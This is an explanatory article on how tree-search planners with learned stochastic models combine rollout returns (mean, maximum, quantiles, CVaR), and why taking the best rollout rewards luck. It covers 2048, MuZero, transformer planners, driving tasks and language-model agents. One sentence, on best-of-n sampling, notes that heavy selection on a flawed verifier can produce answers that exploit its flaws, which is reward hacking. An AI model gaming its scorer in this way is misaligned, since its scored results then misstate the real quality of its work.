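# Optimistic Aggregation in Tree Search over Stochastic Learned Models

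## How a tree search scores an action with a learned model

Tree search lets a program choose an action by working out what might follow from each option. The program starts from the present situation, branches on the available actions, branches again on what might happen next, and repeats this for some number of steps. It then carries numbers from the ends of the branches back to the start to give each action one score, and takes the action with the best score. Chess and Go programs have long done this with the rules of the game built in. Newer work runs the same search on a *learned model*, which is trained to predict what follows an action and stands in for the real environment.

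A search may simulate fifty futures after a single action and get fifty different totals, which it must reduce to one score. It can average them, take the highest, or take something in between, such as the 90th percentile. *Optimistic aggregation* means reducing several such numbers to one score that leans towards the highest.

A high total can mislead in two ways. It may reflect *luck*, meaning that the environment's randomness favored the agent in that simulation but won't do so reliably. This can happen even when the model is perfect. The total may also contain *estimation error*, the gap between a score and the true expected value, because the program ran too few simulations or its model of the world is inaccurate.

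### A full board in 2048

The puzzle game 2048, whose rules Guei (2023) sets out in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, is small enough to show all the parts. The board has sixteen cells, and the tiles carry powers of two. The player slides all the tiles in one of four directions. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one of twice the value, and the player scores that value. The game then adds a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 to a random empty cell. Play ends when no slide changes the board.

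In 2048, the arrangement of tiles is the *state*, a slide is an *action*, and the points from merging are the *reward*. The *return* is the total reward from some moment until the end of the game. Many tasks multiply rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay, but in 2048 γ is 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives each slide a probability in each state.

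A *rollout* is one simulated continuation from a state. The policy picks a slide, and the model supplies the merge and the new tile. These steps repeat until the rollout ends, and the program then adds up the points to get the return. The term comes from backgammon, where players judged a position by rolling the dice and playing it out many times. Two rollouts from the same board and first slide will usually give different returns because the new tiles differ.

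Playing to the end every time is slow, so a search can instead use a *value function*, a learned estimate of the expected return from a state or action. For 2048, this has to be an approximation because the game has about 1.2 × 10²⁰ possible boards by Guei's count, far too many for a table with one entry each.

### Decision nodes and chance nodes

Suppose the board is full, with two 8s side by side in a row and two 4s touching in a column. Sliding left merges the 8s for 16 points. Sliding up merges the 4s for 8 points. (Right and down are legal too, but two actions are enough for the arithmetic.) Either slide leaves one empty cell, so only two things can happen next. With invented values for the boards that follow, the tree looks like this:

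```
full board                              [decision node]
├── slide left, +16 points              [chance node]
│     ├── new 2, probability 0.9  →  board worth 100
│     └── new 4, probability 0.1  →  board worth 300
└── slide up, +8 points                 [chance node]
      ├── new 2, probability 0.9  →  board worth 140
      └── new 4, probability 0.1  →  board worth 60
```

The agent chooses the branch at a *decision node*, while the environment determines it at a *chance node*. The board at the chance node, after the slide and before the new tile appears, is called the *afterstate*.

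The Bellman optimality equation defines the correct score for such a tree. In words: the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average, weighted by probability, of the reward plus the value of the state that follows. In symbols:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* an action, *s′* the next state, *r* the reward, and *p* the probability of that next state and reward given the action. The maximum is over actions and the sum is over outcomes. Sliding left is worth 16 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 136. Sliding up is worth 8 + 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 60 = 140. So the player should slide up, and the board is worth 140. Replacing the sum with a second maximum would give left a score of 316 and up a score of 148, which would be right only if the player could also choose the tile.

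*Expectimax search* applies the equation directly down to a fixed depth, where it uses the value function, but the number of boards grows quickly with depth. An afterstate with ten empty cells has twenty possible successors, so with four slides to choose from, one turn of lookahead gives eighty boards and three turns give about half a million. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, describes an earlier method that reduces this number by sampling. It draws a fixed number of outcomes for each action, averages at the chance nodes and maximises at the decision nodes. The size of its tree does not depend on the number of states, but the search can still take an overwhelming amount of computation, partly because it samples hopeless actions as much as good ones.

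### The four steps of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one simulation at a time and gives most simulations to actions that look promising. Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* The program walks down the existing tree from the root. At a decision node it picks an action by a formula (below). At a chance node it draws an outcome at random, with the model's probabilities.
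2. *Expansion.* On reaching the edge of the tree it adds a new node.
3. *Simulation.* It plays a rollout from the new node to the end of the game, or takes an estimate from a value function instead.
4. *Backup.* It carries the result back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every node it passed and updating that node's value.

*Backup* also refers to the rule used in the last step to compute a node's value from the values or returns below it. After hundreds of simulations, the program chooses an action. In Guei's description it takes the most visited action, while Kocsis and Szepesvári take the one with the highest average return. These are usually the same after a long search.

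The usual selection formula comes from the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must find the best one while playing. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". With payouts scaled to lie between 0 and 1, always play the machine *j* with the highest

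$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where *x̄ⱼ* is the machine's average payout so far, *nⱼ* the number of times the gambler has played it, and *n* the number of plays in total. Say that after 100 plays machine A has an average of 0.6 from 90 plays and machine B an average of 0.4 from 10. A's index is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B's is 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the next play goes to B. The square root is the width of a confidence interval. For any given number of plays of a machine, the chance that its true mean lies above the index is at most *n*⁻⁴, one in a hundred million at *n* = 100. Auer and colleagues proved that the total loss from playing worse machines then grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

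UCB1 is optimistic, plainly, but its optimism decides only where to sample next. The bonus never enters the value that the backup carries upward. If a machine looks good by accident, the rule plays it more, and the extra plays pull its average back towards the truth. An optimistic *final* score gets no such correction, because the program acts on it straight away. (The correction also works only as well as the simulator does. More samples from a wrong model converge on the wrong model's answer.)

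Kocsis and Szepesvári placed one such bandit at every decision node and named the result UCT. The payouts at a node drift as the search improves its choices further down the tree, so the bonus needs a larger constant. With that change, they proved that the error in the estimated value at the root shrinks in proportion to log *n* / *n*, and that the probability of picking a wrong action goes to zero.

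Their backup differs from the Bellman equation only at decision nodes, where it averages all the returns that passed through, including those from bad actions, instead of taking the maximum over actions. With enough simulations, the average converges to the best action's value because a growing share of visits goes to that action. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that in a short search the average tends to underestimate the value and the maximum to overestimate it.

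### What MuZero changed

A tree search needs a way to simulate the results of actions. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, used the rules of the game to determine the position after a move, which moves were legal, and when the game ended. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, uses a neural network for all three inside the tree and checks which moves are legal only at the root.

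The network has three parts. The first turns the observations so far (the board, or the last frames of a video game) into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value. Training optimizes only the accuracy of the predicted rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state need not correspond to any real board.

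MuZero follows the usual steps of tree search but doesn't play games out to the end. When it adds a node, it sums the node's predicted value and the predicted rewards along the path, then uses the total to update a running mean for each action on that path. Its selection formula resembles UCB1 but multiplies the bonus by the policy's probability for the action, so unlikely moves get few simulations.

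MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, search with the learned model worked as well as search with a perfect simulator, even when searches were up to a hundred times longer than those in training. But in Atari, longer searches stopped improving play at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

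The model's errors are visible in the search tree. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states into boards for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and found nodes where a stone had been placed on an occupied point and others that continued after the game was over. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level, but the backup averages the value of every such node in with the rest.

MuZero's model is also deterministic, so one hidden state and one action give one next hidden state. The tree therefore has no chance nodes, and in a random environment the value it assigns to a sequence of actions can include the effect of luck. Suppose that in the training games the player slid left and then slid up only when a helpful tile had appeared in between. The value learned for "left, then up" is then an average over helpful tiles, and the search can select that sequence even when no helpful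 tile has appeared. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this bias but reports that MuZero still did surprisingly well in random environments. Part of the reason is that the policy steers the search away from the rarer branches where the bias does harm.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) restores chance nodes to the search tree. Its algorithm, Stochastic MuZero, predicts an afterstate from the action, then a probability for each possible outcome, and the search samples outcomes from these probabilities. It matched or exceeded the best earlier results in 2048 and backgammon and played Go as well as MuZero. Guei gives its average 2048 score as roughly 510,000 points. Chance nodes add branches to the tree, so the same number of simulations searches less deeply.

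### The same parts in a language model

When a language model works through a maths problem, the state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the next reasoning step, such as one line of a derivation. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next line. A rollout is a complete solution sampled from the policy, and the reward at the end is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses largely the same notation from small grid worlds to reasoning models and extends it to "verifier-based objectives".

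A *verifier* is a model or program that scores full or partial answers, and it serves as the value function. Verifiers that score partial answers match this role most closely, while one that scores only full answers is closer to a substitute for the reward.

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest search of this kind. The program samples *n* complete answers, scores each with the verifier and returns the one with the highest score. This is a tree of depth one, where the root is the only decision node, each of its *n* branches is a complete answer, and its value is the maximum of their scores.

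A tree search over a language model's solutions has no chance nodes, because adding a line to a solution has exactly one result, the same text with that line added. The sampling is random, but that randomness belongs to the policy, and the program can discard a sample it has no use for, which a 2048 player cannot do with a tile. The program can therefore choose the answer with the highest score. The weak point is the score, since selecting hard enough on a flawed verifier may produce an answer that exploits the flaws (*reward hacking*). Chance nodes are needed again when the model acts on something outside its own text, such as a website that may not respond.

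### Where many numbers become one

In all these systems the planner aggregates in three places.

An action can have several possible outcomes, and the agent doesn't control which one occurs. Under the Bellman equation, an agent that maximizes expected return should score the action by the probability-weighted mean of the outcomes' values.

The agent chooses the action, so the value of a state is the value of its best action. Taking the maximum over actions is therefore correct as long as the action values are correct.

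A tree search may have to combine repeated or rival estimates of one quantity. Fifty rollouts of the same slide give fifty noisy estimates of its expected return, and three separately trained value networks might value the same board at 90, 110 and 160. The Bellman equation gives no rule for combining such estimates, because the values in it are exact. The right rule depends on the kind of errors the estimates contain.

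The return of a single rollout depends on which tiles happened to fall, which slides the policy chose and what mistakes the model made, so a working program can easily fail to separate the three. A planner that scores an action by the highest of fifty returns maximises over all three, although the player controls only the slides.

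## Random outcomes: why the best rollout misleads

Suppose a planner has a perfect model, which produces every outcome with its true probability, so every return it simulates could really happen. Scoring an action by its best rollout still goes wrong, because luck alone can make a rollout's return high.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five states. The agent starts in one state and chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two final states with equal probability. Action 1 leads to a state worth +10 or one worth −10, and action 2 leads to a state worth 6 or one worth 4. The expected return is 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the agent should take action 2.

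Suppose the planner runs *n* rollouts of each action and picks the action with the highest single return. Action 2 never returns more than 6, so the planner picks action 1 if any rollout of it returns +10. All *n* rollouts of action 1 miss the +10 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the planner picks the worse action with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

A planner that compares means is much less likely to choose the wrong action. With three rollouts, the mean for action 1 can only be 10, 3.3, −3.3 or −10, while the mean for action 2 lies between 4 and 6. The planner errs only if all three rollouts of action 1 give +10, which happens one time in eight. With ten rollouts, it errs only if at least eight rollouts of action 1 give +10 (ignoring ties too rare to matter), which happens in 56 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences.

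| Rollouts per action | Best rollout picks the worse action | Mean picks the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5.5% |
| 30 | all but one time in a billion | 0.3% |

Adding rollouts makes the maximum a worse estimate of an action's value, because the maximum converges on the best possible outcome, however improbable, while the mean converges on the expected return. For action 1, which is worth 0, the expected best of *n* rollouts is 10 − 20 × 2⁻ⁿ, already 7.5 at *n* = 3. Rarer high returns take more rollouts to appear. One with a chance of one in a thousand turns up in about 5% of searches with 50 rollouts and in 99% of searches with 5,000. A planner could therefore pass its tests with few rollouts and fail with many.

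The maximum does this harm because the two actions differ in spread. If both carried the same gamble on top of different fixed payments, the maximum would inflate both scores equally on average and would tend to rank them correctly. (A high quantile shares the fault here, since the 90th percentile of action 1 is also 10.)

### Planning as sequence prediction

Villaflor and colleagues use the example to explain a flaw in two planners from 2021, although neither planner explicitly computes a "best rollout". Both do *offline* reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past play and can't try anything new, and both train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on that record as if it were text.

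*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which generates a possible future as a single sequence of states, actions and rewards, with an estimate at each step of the reward still to come. It plans with *beam search*, a standard procedure for generating text that keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each one, and drops all but the best. Text generation usually ranks the sequences by probability, but the Trajectory Transformer ranks them by the reward so far plus the estimated reward to come.

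The problem arises because the search extends each sequence by a whole transition, which includes both the action and its outcome. It therefore compares "action 1, then the state worth +10" with "action 1, then the state worth −10" as though the agent could choose between them. The search keeps the +10 sequence and drops the other, so the agent takes action 1.

Janner and colleagues generate actions and states together to keep the search close to actions that appear in the data, where the model is reliable. They argue that this removes the need for an explicit penalty on unfamiliar actions. It protects against estimation error, but not against choosing a plan because its sampled outcome was lucky. The search also draws candidate transitions according to their probability, which will screen out a good outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance but not one with a one-in-two chance.

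*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to choose actions without search. The network learns to predict which action was taken in the data, given the state and the eventual return. At play time, the user supplies a target return and the network outputs an action. Villaflor and colleagues point out that in the five-state task, the network picks action 1 if the target is 10, the highest return in the data. It does so because every episode that returned 10 began with action 1. But action 1 leads to a return of 10 only half the time, and the choice should depend on that probability, not on how often episodes that returned 10 began with action 1.

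Asking for a lower return doesn't reliably help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with one sure payment of 1 and two gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training episodes come from a random player who chose all three options equally often. Among the episodes that ended with exactly 1, the player had taken the sure payment in two thirds and won that gamble in one third. When asked for a return of 1, a network that has learned these data perfectly chooses the two options in the same proportions, so it earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data can't fix this, since the network already has the proportions right.

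Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no information about how the environment's random events turned out, given the actions. A return of 10 is far from meeting this condition, because the good state follows action 1 half the time overall but every time in episodes that returned 10.

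Their own method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups. A training penalty keeps the group labels from helping to predict what the environment did next. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains the same kind of network on those averages, which in effect averages over chance before any planning begins. On a simplified 2048 where the player wins by making a 128 tile, the ordinary return-conditioned network won 57% of games at its best setting and ESPER won 81%. Training the ordinary network on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its results.

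### A car that may brake

The cleanest experiment on the effect of taking the maximum comes from Villaflor and colleagues, who changed the aggregation rule and kept the learned models the same. In their task, a car follows another along a straight road for ten seconds. In half the trials, the car in front brakes at the last possible moment and stops just short of the 70-metre mark before going on. In the other half, it speeds up and continues. The following car has no way to tell beforehand which will happen. It earns reward for distance covered and loses 100 for a collision.

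Villaflor and colleagues built a planner, SPLT, that trains one model of how the agent might drive and another of how the world might respond. Each model takes a small code as input. In this task the codes give eight driving styles and four world responses, so the planner can simulate all 32 combinations. It scores each driving style by the *worst* of its four returns and follows the style with the highest score. For comparison, they also ran the planner with each style scored by the *best* of its four returns.

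| Planner | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT, worst world response | 78.5 | 100% |
| SPLT, best world response | 46.6 | 69% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Best driver in the training data | 78.6 | 100% |

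The car in front brakes in only half the trials, so the optimistic version's 31% failure rate means it hit the car in roughly three of every five trials where the car braked. The Decision Transformer with the highest target hit the car in all of the trials where it braked.

The experiment has no version that averages over the four responses, so it is evidence against using the maximum, but not evidence that using the worst case is better than using the mean. The worst case and the mean can lead to different choices. Given a choice between a certain return of 4 and an even chance of 3 or 100, a worst-case planner takes the 4, even though the gamble has an expected return of 51.5.

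The other rows show that optimism is awkward to control indirectly. The Decision Transformer had a good target return, but finding it took trials in the environment, and Villaflor and colleagues call the best value quite arbitrary. The more aggressive Trajectory Transformer sometimes crashed but still received more reward than the default, which drove about as cautiously as a network that imitates the data. A smaller reward for distance or a larger penalty for crashing would have reversed that order.

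In CARLA, a far more realistic driving simulator, the differences were smaller. On routes through a town that was not in the training data, SPLT succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the Trajectory Transformer and 95.3% for plain imitation. Villaflor and colleagues suspect the optimism bias here too, but they did not isolate it as they had on the straight road. A method that learns a conservative value function and does no planning succeeded 99.0% of the time. On simulated walking and running tasks with no randomness, SPLT averaged 72.9 and the Trajectory Transformer 78.9. This fits the diagnosis, because the agent can repeat the best sequence in those tasks.

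### Chess with an unseen opponent

A planner can also face uncertainty in a game whose rules involve no chance. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained two versions of MuZero on about 3.5 million recorded chess games between people. The two-player version searches over its own moves and the opponent's. The single-player version searches over only its own moves and treats the opponent's replies as part of the environment. Against the chess engine Stockfish, the single-player version did considerably worse, and more simulations per move made it worse still. Tripling its training did not fix this.

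The best rollout misleads because of a bias that lets MuZero plan "left, then up" in 2048 as if a helpful tile had already appeared. In chess, the search can plan a knight move and then a queen capture without checking whether the opponent's reply allows the capture.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* contains a plausible explanation for the effect of longer searches. The learned value is correct after one action and becomes biased only after the second. The backup averages the values of all the nodes below an action, so the correct value has a large weight in a short search, but the biased values outweigh it in a long one.

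Ozair and colleagues restored the strength of the two-player version without explicitly showing the program the opponent's moves. They trained a network to compress what happened between two of the player's turns into a short code, and put a node for that code after every action. The search can then pick codes in three ways. A neutral rule follows their predicted probabilities. An adversarial rule also favours codes that are bad for the player, and a cooperative rule favours codes that are good for the player, which is optimistic aggregation at a chance node. With the adversarial rule, the program played as well as two-player MuZero. With the neutral rule it played less well, and more simulations did not seem to help. They attribute the gap to the training games, which came from people of widely varying skill, so the neutral search averaged over the replies of a typical human when its opponent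 was Stockfish.

So the mean is the right score only where chance decides the outcome and the probabilities are correct. Against an opponent who wants the player to lose, the right score is the minimum. Even 2048 can require either score, since Guei describes a two-player version for teaching in which the search alternates between maximum and minimum.

The chance nodes of Stochastic MuZero follow the neutral rule, which suits real dice. Antonoglou and colleagues found that it had learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, so its Go tree is in effect an ordinary MuZero tree. Its backgammon play improved with more simulations, and with a much smaller search it beat the top setting of the program GNU Backgammon, which examines several million positions per move.

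### When the best rollout is the right score

Taking the maximum over rollouts is correct under three conditions: the agent can reproduce the winning branch or keep what it produced, the branch's score is exact, and only the best result counts, so failed rollouts carry no penalty. The agent can then choose among the finished rollouts, so the point where they meet is a decision node, where the Bellman equation takes a maximum.

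A maze with fixed walls meets all three. Say the program simulates fifty random walks from the entrance, and one reaches the exit in twelve steps. The mean gives the entrance a score of 0.02, which measures how well a random walker does. The maximum gives it 1, which is correct because the agent can repeat those twelve steps. All the variation between walks came from the policy. Paster and colleagues make the same point about deterministic tasks in general, and it helps explain why methods that can't distinguish luck from skill had done so well on benchmarks with little randomness.

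Now make the floor slippery, so that each step goes astray with probability 0.1. The same twelve steps succeed without a slip only 28% of the time. A planner can detect the difference by replaying the winning actions through the model many times and averaging the results. In the fixed maze the average stays at 1. In the five-state task, replaying action 1 gives an average near 0, whatever its best rollout was. (On a slippery floor the replay is somewhat too harsh, since a real agent would notice a slip and correct its course.)

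Text that a language model has already written is easy to keep, so best-of-*n* sampling meets all three conditions if the verifier is exact, though most are not. The program must save the best completion, or it will accidentally violate the first condition. Suppose it scores a half-finished solution by the best of ten completions, discards them all, and then writes a new one. The new completion is a fresh draw, so its expected quality is the mean of the ten.

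Simulated web pages are harder, and language-model agents increasingly plan with them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to predict what a website will do before the agent clicks. This replaces tree search on the live site, which is often impractical because an agent can't back up and try again on a real site. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a family of such agents that propose several actions, simulate the immediate consequence of each, score the results and take the best. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds a loop in which, if every action looks doubtful in simulation, the agent returns the objections to the model that proposed the actions and asks for new ones.

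If the simulation is random and each candidate action gets only one rollout, choosing the highest score also favors lucky rollouts, even though taking the maximum over actions is legitimate in itself. Suppose five candidates each yield a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and a sixth always yields 5. With one simulation per candidate, the agent will choose one of the five gambles 97% of the time, even if the simulator is perfect. Simulating each candidate several times and averaging the results before comparing them would remove most of the problem, but would take several times as much computation.

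*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes a harder case. Its agent plans a sequence of calls to outside software tools, has a language model simulate the replies, and revises the plan until it looks viable or the agent reaches a stopping rule. It then selects the best plan from everything it simulated. Stopping at the first success can have the same effect as picking the best of several random outcomes. If a plan works 30% of the time and each revision changes only the simulated reply, five attempts will produce at least one apparent success 83% of the time, but the plan will still work only 30% of the time. Real revisions presumably improve the plan as well, and a call that looks up a stored record has only one true reply, so the risk there is an inaccurate simulation rather than chance. But when a call depends on how busy a server is or whether an item is still in stock, the agent can execute the plan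 it selected and get a different reply from the simulated one.

The same problem arises with simulated users. Suppose an agent drafts an offer, simulates ten responses, and scores the draft by the most enthusiastic one. The agent then knows only that somebody might accept, not how likely the actual customer is to accept in the one response they will give.

The case for using the maximum is strongest when the player can retry. Suppose the player in the five-state task repeats one action and keeps only the best result. With two tries, the expected best result is 5 for action 1 and 5.5 for action 2, so action 2 is still better. With three tries, the values are 7.5 and 5.75, so action 1, the gamble, is better. If the player can switch actions between tries, gambling is better even with two tries, because taking action 1 first and then action 2 if it fails gives an expected 7.5. Systems that look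 for a single proof or a record-breaking design can often make thousands of tries.

If every try counts towards the total, though, three rounds of action 1 are worth 0 and three of action 2 are worth 15. If failed tries really carry no penalty, the score should be the expected best of *k* tries, where *k* is the number the agent will get in the real world, not the number of simulated rollouts.

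## Quantiles and tail averages of rollout returns

The highest return tends to rise as a planner adds rollouts, so what a score based on the maximum measures depends on the number of rollouts. A *quantile* avoids this because it fixes in advance the fraction of returns that should fall below the score.

Let *Z* be the random return that follows an action, and τ a fraction between 0 and 1. The τ-quantile is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least τ:

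$$q_\tau(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \tau\}$$

The 0.5 quantile is the median, and finance calls a low quantile the *value at risk*. To estimate the 0.1 quantile from 50 rollouts, a planner sorts the returns and takes the fifth lowest. (Quantilizers, which sample an action from the top-ranked ones, apply the idea to actions instead of returns.)

The same scale shows where the maximum sits. If returns never tie, one rollout falls below the *u*-quantile with probability *u*, and all *n* rollouts do so with probability *uⁿ*. The position of the highest return then has density *n uⁿ⁻¹*, and its average position is

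$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The best of 9 rollouts falls on average at the 0.9 quantile, the best of 50 at about 0.98, and the best of 999 at 0.999. With a fixed quantile, extra rollouts make the estimate more precise without changing which quantile is estimated.

A stable target can still lead the planner to choose the worse action. In the two-action example, where action 1 returns +10 or −10 and action 2 returns 6 or 4, the 0.9 quantiles are 10 and 6, so the planner takes action 1 and loses 5 points on average. The 0.1 quantiles are −10 and 4, so the planner takes action 2, but this is the right choice only because the better action also varies less. If action 1 returned +40 or −10, its mean would be 15, three times that of action 2, and a planner using the 0.1 quantile would still choose action 2. This is *risk aversion*, the avoidance of real variation in outcomes,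 and whether an agent should have it depends on the task.

### A rare crash

Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which always returns 4, or a shortcut, which returns 6 on 99 trips out of 100 and ends in a crash on the other.

| Score | Main road | Shortcut, crash returns −100 | Shortcut, crash returns −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4.94 | −4.06 |
| 0.1 quantile | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 4 | −4.6 | −94.6 |

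Fewer than a tenth of trips end in a crash, so the 0.1 quantile of the shortcut's return is 6 however bad a crash is. In the last column, a planner using this supposedly cautious quantile takes the shortcut, even though one using the mean would not.

The bottom row is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which averages all the quantiles up to τ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(Z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau q_u(Z)\,du$$

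For the first shortcut, the worst 10% of trips consists of the 1% that crash and another 9% that return 6, which gives (0.01 × (−100) + 0.09 × 6) / 0.1 = −4.6. At τ = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return. From *n* rollouts, a planner estimates it by averaging the lowest τ*n* returns. (Papers that count costs average the highest ones.)

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object on the same grounds to rules that only cap the probability of a bad outcome. Such rules suit yes-or-no events like collisions, but they don't account for how bad the outcome is beyond the threshold. Banking regulators also came to prefer the tail average, and in 2014 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. Majumdar and Pavone don't recommend planning only for the worst case, since a car that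 did so would never drive.

### How many rollouts a tail needs

With 50 rollouts, the fifth-lowest return can easily lie between the true 0.02 and 0.18 quantiles. The tail average, which uses only five of the 50 returns, has a worse problem because in 61% of searches none of the rollouts contains the 1% crash. The planner then scores the shortcut at 6, the same score the quantile gives it. With 500 rollouts, the crash is missing from fewer than 1% of searches. Missing a rare disaster always makes the score too high, so a cautious criterion tends to become optimistic when there are too few rollouts.

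*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) proves a guarantee that requires a number of visits to each node that grows with 1/τ², where τ is the tail fraction. Going from the worst 10% of returns to the worst 1% therefore requires a hundred times as many visits.

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect with a learned predictor. In the simulation, a robot car drives along a road while a pedestrian crosses slowly or quickly. A network trained on past crossings generates possible paths for the pedestrian, and the planner chooses accelerations that keep the tail average of the collision cost low. With fewer than 16 sampled paths, the planner underestimated the risk and chose noticeably more dangerous trajectories.

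Nishimura and colleagues account for risk during training rather than planning. They train another network to make the predictor generate dangerous paths more often, just enough that the plain average cost over its paths matches the tail average over the original ones. An ordinary planner that averages costs then becomes risk-averse without any change to its code, and it stays safe even with very few samples. They warn that the method may still underestimate the risk of extremely unlikely catastrophes.

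### Time inconsistency

A planner that maximises the mean can work backwards through a tree, because the average of the averages is the overall average. Quantiles and tail averages don't combine this way. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example:

```
start                                       [decision node]
├── left   →  −4 for certain
└── right                                   [chance node]
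      ├── probability 0.9  →  2
      └── probability 0.1  →  state B       [decision node]
            ├── safe    →  0 for certain
            └── gamble  →  1 (probability 0.9) or −2 (probability 0.1)
```

An agent that scores plans by the average of their worst 10% of returns, and applies this criterion afresh in each state, will plan to gamble in B and then back out when it gets there. At the start, the worst 10% of futures after "right" are exactly those that pass through B, so a plan to gamble there scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 and a plan to play safe scores 0. In B, the worst 10% of the gamble is the −2 alone, so the gamble scores −2 and the safe action still scores 0. The 0.1 quantile also reverses the preference, because the gamble scores 1 at the start and −2 in B, while the safe action scores 0 both times.

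One fix is to keep the objective as seen from the start and adjust the risk level along the way. Here τ starts at 0.1 and becomes 1 in B, where the agent maximises the mean and gambles as planned. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) handles quantiles similarly, but each step of its calculation generally needs the later values at every quantile level. For CVaR, a popular method stores the current risk level as part of the state. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that this method's value function can overestimate how well a policy does in the tail. They also construct a problem where no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

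The other repair is to *nest* the criterion, scoring each chance node by the CVaR of the scores below it. This fits the backup of a tree search, and the agent never reverses its plan. But its caution compounds with depth, since the worst tenth of the worst tenth of the worst tenth is one future in a thousand. Gagne and Dayan add a chain of unlikely events after B that ends in a return of −5 and has a probability of 0.001 from B, or 0.0001 from the start. To avoid it, the nested agent goes left at the start and accepts a certain −4.

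The approaches also behaved differently on a small grid with a reward of 3 for leaving on the right, a loss of 2 for leaving on the left, and a loss of 15 for falling into the lava pit along the bottom. With τ at 0.18, the committed agent always headed right. The agent that applied the criterion afresh gave up on the right exit when a slip took it nearer the lava, and the nested agent headed for the left exit from its first move. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which criteria that allow step-by-step calculation either restrict the preferences they can express or change what the score means.

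### Tree search with tail scores

An ordinary tree search stores only a running mean for each action, and none of these criteria can be computed from a mean. If one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, the search stores 5 for both. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that store a whole distribution for each action instead. CATSO counts how often the returns fall near each point of a fixed grid, while PATSO keeps the returns themselves and merges the closest pair when memory runs out.

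To select an action during the search, both algorithms draw a random distribution that is plausible given the returns so far, compute its CVaR, and add an exploration bonus. The backup passes up the average of the actions' CVaR scores, weighted by visits. The bonus only guides the search, as in UCB1, and the final choice is the action with the highest CVaR.

Trinh and colleagues proved that, for the nested criterion, the error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In five test problems, searches based on means repeatedly chose branches with good averages and bad tails, such as a short route past a guard or along a cliff. The new algorithms did better on the worst outcomes, and the older ones remained competitive on expected return. Trinh and colleagues designed the problems to make the two criteria conflict, so the results don't show how often the criteria conflict elsewhere. Their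 proof covers the nested score, but the experiments measured performance on the worst fraction of complete runs. They leave learned models to future work.

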